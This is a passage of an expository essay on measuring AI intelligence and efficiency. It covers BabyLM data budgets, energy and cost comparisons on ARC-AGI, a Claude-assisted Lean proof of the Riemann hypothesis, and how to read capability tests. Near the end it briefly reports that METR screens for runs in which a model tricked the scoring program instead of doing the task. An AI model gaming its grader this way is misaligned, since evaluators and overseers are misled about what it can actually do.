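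A network needs far less text than this to learn grammar. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, including transcripts of speech to children, film subtitles and children's books. Many test items are pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model gets an item right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first challenge, reported that the winning model scored higher overall than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens. Llama 2 still did better on the broader tests of language understanding.

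Yian Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that models learn most grammatical features from 10 to 100 million words but need billions to acquire everyday knowledge. Much of Llama 3's training text taught it things that few 13-year-olds know, such as case law and computer programming, so comparing its total with a child's makes it look like a worse learner than it is. But a large gap remains, because no BabyLM entry came close to talking and reasoning like a 13-year-old.

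The best BabyLM entries also made do with less text by using more computation. The first winners trained on their text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. In the 2024 challenge, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and the organisers limited the next year's entrants to ten passes through their text.

Yann LeCun objects that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes), which is more than all the text in Llama 3's training set. However, children born blind learn to speak about as well as others, so the volume of visual data can't explain how children learn language from so few words. Visual data may matter more for learning how objects behave.

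### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that OpenAI used 1,287 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3, or 367 times as much. Meta reported using 30.8 million processor-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. At 700 watts per processor, that comes to 21.6 gigawatt-hours, about 6,000 times the brain's total, excluding cooling and failed experiments.

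Answering a question takes much less energy. Google found that the median text prompt to its Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. Someone who takes ten minutes to write an equally good reply uses 3.3 watt-hours of brain energy, about 14 times as much as the model. Google also reported that its figure had fallen 33-fold in a year.

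The median prompt is usually a simple request, but a reasoning model can write millions of tokens in response to a hard one. OpenAI's o3-preview did this in December 2024, when it became the first model to do well on ARC-AGI-1.

### The price of a right answer

OpenAI ran o3-preview at two settings. At the low setting, it made six attempts at each puzzle and solved 76% of them. It solved 88% at the high setting, where it made 1,024 attempts, used 172 times as much computation and wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, later estimated the cost of the high setting at about $4,500 a puzzle.

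People solve these puzzles in about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize estimated that it could hire someone for about $5 a puzzle. The energy gap was probably even wider. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a 500-token answer from GPT-4o took about 0.3 watt-hours. If o3-preview used the same amount of energy per token, each puzzle took 34 kilowatt-hours, about 200,000 times what a brain uses in 30 seconds.

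In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle. The cost per puzzle had fallen nearly 400-fold in one year. Anyone who thinks of intelligence as doing more with less could fairly have called the earlier, more expensive result brute force.

The same has happened on other benchmarks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at doctoral level, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about fivefold a year after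 two years.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a five- to tenfold fall in price each year. It attributes only about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Competition has to be accounted for because a company can lower its prices by cutting its profit margin, without making its model more efficient. Nils Lehr made a similar point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, noting that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price may be due to subsidy.

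Costs have not fallen in the same way for people who buy these answers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by roughly half each year (0.73 log points). But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. The price of matching last year's performance keeps falling, but buyers move on to this year's models. *The Price of Progress* likewise found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

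Contamination distorts these figures too. If a small, cheap model has seen the test items, the cost of reaching a given score falls even though no ability has become cheaper. When Zhu left out the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year. ARC costs could have been distorted in the same way, since practice on thousands of similar puzzles would make each new one cheaper to solve. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour for each digit in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

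### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, measures economy differently. It consists of short video games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers kept out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

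The score depends on actions, meaning moves that affect the game. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and a model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap of 115%. Twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, since level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. A model that leaves levels unfinished can't get more than the share of the weight it has completed.

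Suppose a game has five levels and a person needs ten actions for each. A model finishes the first four in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 2.5 / 15, or about 17%.

A completion score would have been 80%. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed to finish levels or that it finished them using many more actions than a human. The scores at launch must mostly reflect failure. ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall.

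The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so the human standard is lower than the claim suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one public game, six of ten players completed all seven levels and one completed none. *h* is based only on people who finished the level. At launch it was the second-best result among ten first-time players, The Decoder reported, but ARC Prize soon switched to roughly the middle result among finishers, which is easier to match.

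Even so, scores rose quickly, as the table shows in per cent. The November figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and the July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5 | – |
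| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79 | – |

### What the setups change

Both columns use a harness, the software that connects a model to a test, but they differ in what the harness keeps from one move to the next. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that these changes tripled GPT-5.6's results.

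GPT-6 Astra's main problem on ARC-AGI-3 was memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum reasoning effort, and 96.7% in an adapted setup that kept its earlier reasoning, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The adapted runs also cost less, because the model didn't have to work things out again.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, and thinks a future general intelligence should succeed in it. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players remembered their thoughts from one move to the next.

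A harness can also contain help from its designers. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Claude models using this harness scored about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, but some of the credit belongs to the people who thought of the method. Such help may not carry over to other games. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a specially designed harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. This objection doesn't apply to the adapted setup for GPT-6 Astra, which contains no advice about the games.

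### Few moves, expensive thinking

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. The model also kept compact notes, recording objects, positions and planned moves in a shorthand it made up for each game. This shorthand looks a good deal like the short, predictive descriptions that Krakauer and colleagues want to find. The notes show that the model can summarize an unfamiliar game in a few lines and act on them, but they don't show what the network computed internally.

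However, ARC Prize's score counts only actions, not reasoning steps, so a model may consider thousands of possible moves before making one without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Most of that pays for their time; the electricity to run a brain for ten minutes would cost 0.067 cents.

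So GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of the game than a person but much more money. The model could soon become cheaper than a person, since Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score on game-like tests fell seven- to tenfold a year. If that continues, a $342 game will cost $34 to $49 after one year and $3 to $7 after two. Matching a brain's energy use will take much longer. Even if only 1% of the $342 went on electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the model used 17 kilowatt-hours, about 5,000 times as much as a brain.

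The low number of actions is strong evidence of fast learning only if the games were really new to the model. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so memorising the public ones would not help much. A developer could still train a model on huge numbers of invented games in the same style, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns of this. The games are also small worlds with fixed rules. In summer 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that AI systems struggled to improve through experience in a test with a complex board game. That report predates GPT-6, but learning a ten-minute puzzle may still be a different ability from getting better at a difficult game over many attempts.

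### A very small puzzle solver

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters. GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many. The model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 37% and 5%. On ARC Prize's private puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 40% and 6%, at a cost of about $2 a puzzle.

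The network has two layers, which it uses repeatedly. It holds a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers six times, then uses them to revise the draft, and it repeats this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds. Each update or revision passes through both layers, so an answer can take (6 + 1) × 3 × 16 × 2 = 672 layers' worth of processing. A network with few parameters can therefore still use a lot of computation, but it must reuse the same operations because it has too few parameters for a separate one at each step.

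The model is economical but not broad, so Krakauer and colleagues would not call it intelligent. It can't read a sentence, and solving sudoku or mazes takes a separately trained copy. For ARC, it has to train on the example grids of the puzzles it will be tested on, in about a thousand altered versions of each, and every puzzle gets its own learned label. Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to zero when they replaced this label with a blank or random one, and that voting over a thousand altered versions of the test grid added about 11 percentage points.

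Larger systems have since done far better on the same puzzles, still without an internet connection. The winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, built on a model with four billion parameters, scored 24%. A year later the best entry scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and another team's system scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Success on ARC no longer requires the largest commercial models. But systems built for one competition can still rely heavily on their designers' knowledge of it, which counts against them under Chollet's formula.

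### What to charge for past learning

All these comparisons leave open how much of a solver's past to count. For example, a person might write a one-page letter in ten minutes, and a model might write an equally good one from a single prompt. In this example, the model uses 0.24 watt-hours per letter, the figure for Gemini's median prompt, and its training took 21.6 gigawatt-hours, the figure for Llama 3.1.

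If only the new letter counts, the person uses 3.3 watt-hours and the model uses far less. If everything learned beforehand also counts, the person's total is 3,500 kilowatt-hours for 20 years of growing up, and the model's is 21.6 gigawatt-hours, about 6,000 times as much.

But training a model and raising a child both support many tasks, so the energy they use can be divided among those tasks. If the person does 480,000 ten-minute tasks, or 40 years of full-time work, each task's share of the upbringing is 7.3 watt-hours, and the letter takes 10.6 watt-hours in all. If people send the model ten billion prompts, each prompt's share of the training is 2.2 watt-hours, and the letter takes 2.4 in all. The model then uses less energy than the person again. It would break even with the person after about two billion prompts, and by mid-2025 ChatGPT was already receiving about 2.5 billion a day.

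Counting all 20 years may be unfair to the person, who spent much of that time sleeping or playing. Counting only 13,000 hours of school lowers the energy attributed to the letter to 3.9 watt-hours and raises the break-even point to about six billion prompts. The same side still uses less energy, though the margin changes.

Evolution makes a bigger difference. People are born with brains that are ready to learn language and recognise objects, while a network starts with random weights. A single line of ancestors, counted as one 20-watt brain at a time over the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, would have used about 53 gigawatt-hours, more than twice the energy for training the model. So if each side's whole past counts towards this one letter, including evolution makes the person's energy total higher than the model's.

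| What counts towards the letter | Person | Model | Uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new letter | 3.3 Wh | 0.24 Wh | Model |
| All of the upbringing or training | 3,500 kWh | 21.6 GWh | Person |
| A share of the upbringing or training | 10.6 Wh | 2.4 Wh | Model |
| All of the upbringing or training, and evolution for the person | 53 GWh | 21.6 GWh | Model |

The last row is the easiest to dispute. A model learns from text written by evolved, educated people, so evolution arguably belongs in both columns, which would put the person ahead again. Evolution also passes on very little information compared with what it consumed. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes. Whether people seem to start with little or a great deal depends on whether one counts the size of this inheritance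 or the energy that went into producing it.

Which row to use depends on why someone is asking. An office manager who wants a letter can ignore human evolution. A government planning power stations needs the total for training and use, without dividing it by the number of users. A researcher studying how well a system learns should use none of these rows and instead count the examples or actions it needs on a new task, allowing for any related practice.

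## What solved research problems show

A model cannot be trained on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so open research problems avoid the contamination that spoils many benchmarks. But a solved problem is closer to a medical case report than to a controlled experiment, because companies choose which problems to try, they announce successes more readily than failures, and an expert has often helped. It is most useful as evidence when rival explanations of the success predict different things.

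If a model only repeats memorised answers, it should fail on every open problem. If it reaches right answers by unsound reasoning, its proofs should fail when someone checks every line. If it recombines known methods or searches through huge numbers of candidates, it should do well on problems that a known method can solve and get stuck on those that need a new idea. If a human collaborator supplies the ideas, the model should achieve little alone. If it has a compact understanding of a subject, its solutions should contain ideas that people can learn and reuse.

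### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the series has no finite sum. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of these other zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if his conjecture is true, a standard formula for this number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

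On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement. In it, he says he was combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

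Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The chain was meant to imitate part of an argument from 1969, in which Sergei Stepanov limited the number *N* of solutions that certain equations have in modular arithmetic. Stepanov built a polynomial of degree *D* with a zero at each solution, repeated at least *m* times. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so *mN* ≤ *D* and *N* ≤ *D*/*m*, and more repetition gives a tighter limit. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero, so nobody could simply copy the argument for the original hypothesis. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating the repetition with theta lifts, and Claude suggested using about √*X* of them to study the primes up to *X*.

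Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses Alpöge's contribution and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. This doubt has some support, since Claude failed when Anthropic earlier asked it to resolve the hypothesis, although it did produce a new partial result about the zeta function. But Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of the advanced theory used in the last part of the proof, so he can hardly have supplied that part himself. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so human guidance explains less of that work.

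The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AI for decades. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. This largely answers the worry that Anthropic chose a famous problem only after it turned out to be easy for AI, but it doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

### What the checks rule out

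Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel can check that each step follows from earlier ones. He published no prose version. An answer without a proof would have been worthless, since most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and a model could have guessed "true". All the credit depends on the proof, which a benchmark that scores only answers would not check.

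A proof can still pass Lean's checks without proving the intended result if it adds an axiom that assumes the result, changes the definition of the zeta function to something easier, or exploits a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that Alpöge's proof does none of these. Experts had already put a statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

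Other mathematicians, including Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran their own checks. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also cover the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about an infinite family of related functions.

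Claude therefore did not recall a finished proof, because no correct one existed, and it did not take an invalid shortcut. A 940-page proof by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo became public the same day, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Even if a model had memorised a faulty proof like that, the checkers would have rejected it.

Search is harder to rule out. Lean can reliably check whether a proof is correct, which helps a search. Blind search would still be hopeless, because even two plausible choices at each of 76,000 lines, the length of a later version, would give 2^76,000 possible texts, a number with almost 23,000 digits. A model can do far better by checking small results one at a time, because a mistake then spoils only one of them. However, Lean can confirm only that a small result is true, so Alpöge or Claude had to judge whether it was a step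 towards the Riemann hypothesis.

None of these checks measures how efficiently a problem was solved. A Lean file contains no record of the failed attempts, computing time or training behind it, so the same file could result from a sudden insight or a month of trial and error.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Marcus called the proof "hardly elegant", citing its supposed length of 250,000 pages. Alpöge had given that figure himself but soon admitted that it was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version has about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

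On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Sernau's team also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The number of lines depends on how much a proof repeats itself and how compactly its authors write it, and it leaves out everything the proof borrows from Mathlib. Formal length is therefore a poor measure of the number of ideas, and 76,000 lines is only an upper limit on the length the proof needs.

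The overall plan is fairly short. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps it as 14 components, with one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it:

- The estimate concerns weighted sums over the primes up to *x* and their powers, after subtracting the expected value. It says that certain combinations of these sums stay below *x*^(½ + 9*ε*), where *ε* can be as small as one likes, throughout arbitrarily late ranges from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2).
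- A zero with real part *β* greater than ½ would make the sums swing by roughly *x*^*β*. For a small enough *ε*, they could not stay below the limit throughout such a range, so no such zero exists.
- The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs a zero with real part *β* with one with real part 1 − *β*. A zero to the left of ½ would need a partner to the right, so there are none on the left either.

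A student who has taken complex analysis could follow this outline, but the hard estimate is more difficult to understand. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the estimate to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean proof establishes that the estimate is true, but the guide does not yet explain why.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis result as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced on the same day. His first impression was that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to highly symmetrical functions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

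These descriptions fit the view that Claude recombines what people have already discovered, but the chain of √*X* theta lifts appears to be new. A proof built from existing work can still be original if it combines that work in a new way. Andrew Wiles also relied on decades of other people's work when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Alpöge could pass the idea of the chain on to other mathematicians in one sentence, and Krakauer and colleagues consider this kind of communication a mark of human intelligence.

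### Ten billion billion curves

AI's record on elliptic curves looks much more like search. These curves have equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are fractions. The curve *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution (3, 5). The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another solution. Drawing more lines in this way, and reflecting points across the horizontal axis, produces infinitely many. When a curve has infinitely many solutions, its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach them all, which is 1 for this curve.

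Curves of high rank are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the record in days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the amateur number theorist Samuel Li and others have since searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32.

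Such a find is easy to check. *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 solutions for one of the curves. Anyone can put them into the curve's equation, and a standard calculation confirms that they are independent. The rank is "at least" 32 because the curve may have another independent solution that nobody has found.

All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which cuts a particular surface into slices that are elliptic curves. The mathematician Andrej Dujella told Quanta Magazine that a human constructed the geometric object behind these records two decades ago. Li has found several other surfaces that work about as well, so the search was not entirely mechanical.

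Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, half-expected a new record every week after the curves of rank 30 and 31 appeared. That would have happened if someone had a method for producing arbitrarily high ranks, but the records stopped at 32. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has the new idea needed to find out. This is what one would expect from a fast search with an old method. The Riemann proof, by contrast, settled a question that searching could not have settled.

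### Proofs by exhaustive computation

Computers were completing proofs that no person could check by hand long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They argued that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. It then took a computer more than a thousand hours to confirm that none of those arrangements could occur in such a map.

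In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used far more computation on another colouring problem. They asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, and the program used logical deductions to rule out huge groups of them at once. Its proof still took up 200 terabytes, and it doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825.

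Hardly anyone calls that program intelligent, although it produced a checkable proof of an open statement, so such a proof cannot be enough to establish intelligence. The Riemann case is different because the zeta function has infinitely many zeros, and no computer could finish checking them. Computers had already confirmed that about 12 trillion zeros fit the hypothesis, without proving it. Claude contributed to the argument itself, whereas Appel and Haken devised the argument that reduced an infinite number of maps to a finite list and used a computer to work through the list.

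Krakauer and colleagues concede that many problems may require brute force, and a result in logic supports them. If a computer could calculate, for any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could find out whether the statement had a proof by checking every text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so no program can calculate such a limit. Some short statements must therefore have only extremely long proofs.

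A long proof is weak evidence that its solver is unintelligent, because there may be no shorter one. Nobody knows the length of the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. People write very long proofs too. The classification of finite simple groups, a central result about symmetry, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. But if a problem can be solved only by brute force, that also helps Krakauer and colleagues, because solving it is then no evidence of intelligence in their sense of doing more with less, however hard it was.

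### Proofs that people do not understand

The geometer William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour proof arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. AI has made this complaint more pressing. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs have always been a proxy for human understanding, and are a worse proxy when machines can produce them without that understanding. He proposes that mathematicians receive academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, much as they have for new proofs.

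In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids prompted the discussion. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster compared the solution to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The comparison fits the contest to prove theorems first, but it fits the rest of mathematics less well, because a good proof often gives mathematicians tools for the next problem, while a chess game is over when someone wins.

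AI can also help write proofs that people understand. Another of the three results on Tao's list, about fluids without friction, came with a human-readable proof that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote with heavy AI assistance. But a readable proof may differ from the one a computer has checked. Torres cites a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one.

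### A refutation or another kind of ability

In 2021 critics called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together text without understanding it. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The apparent proof is evidence against the view that models can only repeat or blend solved examples, since anyone who held that view should have expected them to fail. But it doesn't show whether a model takes shortcuts on a particular test, such as whether it ignores the five small kiwis in a school word problem for the right reason.

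Critics can also accept the proof as a great achievement and still deny that it shows intelligence as they define it. Claude had an expert guide, a perfect checker in Lean and a vast literature, and the first version of the proof was enormously wasteful. This view does less to explain steps like the choice of √*X* theta lifts, since checking in Lean could not have revealed how long a chain to try. Claude might have made one such suggestion by luck, but Alpöge says it made tens of them. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which developed Claude, and other mathematicians could assess this claim better with the full record of the conversations, including the suggestions that failed.

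Alpöge expects the method to extend to an even broader version of the hypothesis. If this takes only a few changes to the present argument, it would be a clear case of doing more with less. It would be even better evidence if a mathematician learned the central idea from a lecture and used it to solve a different problem.

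## How to read a capability test

Most claims about what models can do rest on test scores. A score of 90% on a set of mathematics questions means that the model answered nine-tenths of them correctly. People also use that score to claim that the model will do as well on other questions, that it can reason mathematically, or that it thinks like a mathematician. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond the score.

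### Four claims behind one score

| Claim | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|
| The model solved these items. | A check that the marking was right and that the model did not cheat |
| It will solve similar items. | Accuracy on new and altered items, with people's accuracy on the same items for comparison |
| It has the general ability. | Agreement between different tests of that ability, and success on real tasks that need it |
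| It works as people do, or as cheaply. | For the method, a comparison of reasoning, errors and internal procedure with people's. For the cost, a count of everything spent on the answers, including failed attempts |

A model can get credit for test items it didn't solve. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it looks for runs in which a model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to rescore them.

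Claims about general ability are harder to support. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two conditions from psychology. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. Those scores should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity. In the simplest statistical model,

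*x* = *a* + *bη* + *e*,

where *x* is a model's score on a benchmark, *a* is the average score, *η* is how far the model's ability lies above or below average, *b* is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and *e* is everything peculiar to the benchmark, including luck. If two mathematics benchmarks both reflect mathematical reasoning, they share *η*, so models that do well on one should do well on the other.

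The condition that tests of the same ability should agree is often too easy to meet with language models. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on two mathematics benchmarks may correlate closely with each other and almost as closely with scores on a history quiz. The scores would then show that some models are better overall, but not that the benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning in particular.

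### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 180 of 200 test questions correctly, or 90%. Testers then alter every question without changing the method it requires, and the model gets 150 right, or 75%. Experts also read the reasoning behind the 180 correct answers to the original questions and find it valid for 144 of them, or 80%. So the model gave a correct answer with valid reasoning on 144 of the 200 original questions, or 72%.

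If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% when the questions are altered, someone who expects to ask questions like the altered ones can expect 75% accuracy, whatever caused the fall. If the same changes lower people's accuracy by five points, about ten of the model's 15 lost points still need an explanation.

The totals can't show that the model kept the answers it had reasoned out and lost the rest, even though the 72% and the 75% are so close. The table gives two ways the model could have got 150 altered questions right.

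| Answer to the original question | Questions | Altered version right, case A | Altered version right, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with valid reasoning | 144 | 137 | 114 |
| Right, with invalid reasoning | 36 | 11 | 28 |
| Wrong | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 150 |

In case A, the model kept 95% of its well-reasoned answers and only 31% of the others, so bad reasoning predicted failure. In case B, it kept 79% of its well-reasoned answers and 78% of the others, so the loss must come from something that affected both groups alike, such as slips in longer calculations. Testers can tell these cases apart only if they save the results for each question.

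The example doesn't show whether the model can reason mathematically in general, because all the questions came from one test. It also doesn't show how much computation the answers took. The model could have scored 90% by making 50 attempts at each question and submitting its most common answer, which would take about 50 times as much computation as a single attempt.

### Mitchell's six principles

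Psychologists have long had to test minds that cannot explain themselves, such as those of babies and animals. In her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, which led to an article in *AI Magazine* in 2026, Mitchell drew six principles from their work. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains them with examples:

- Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A smiling baby is probably happy, but a monkey with the same expression is terrified, and a robot smiles because a program moved its motors.
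- Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that would produce the same behaviour. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans.
- Vary the test items to find out whether success is robust and carries over to new cases, as Lewis and Mitchell did with altered alphabets.
- Be curious about the mechanism. Many young children can count before they understand numbers as quantities, and psychologists have invented experiments that reveal the difference.
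- Distinguish performance from competence, since a solver may have an ability and fail to show it, or succeed without having it.
- Study failures, and take negative results seriously. One analysis found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely string of words than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer, which is a trace of its training to predict text.

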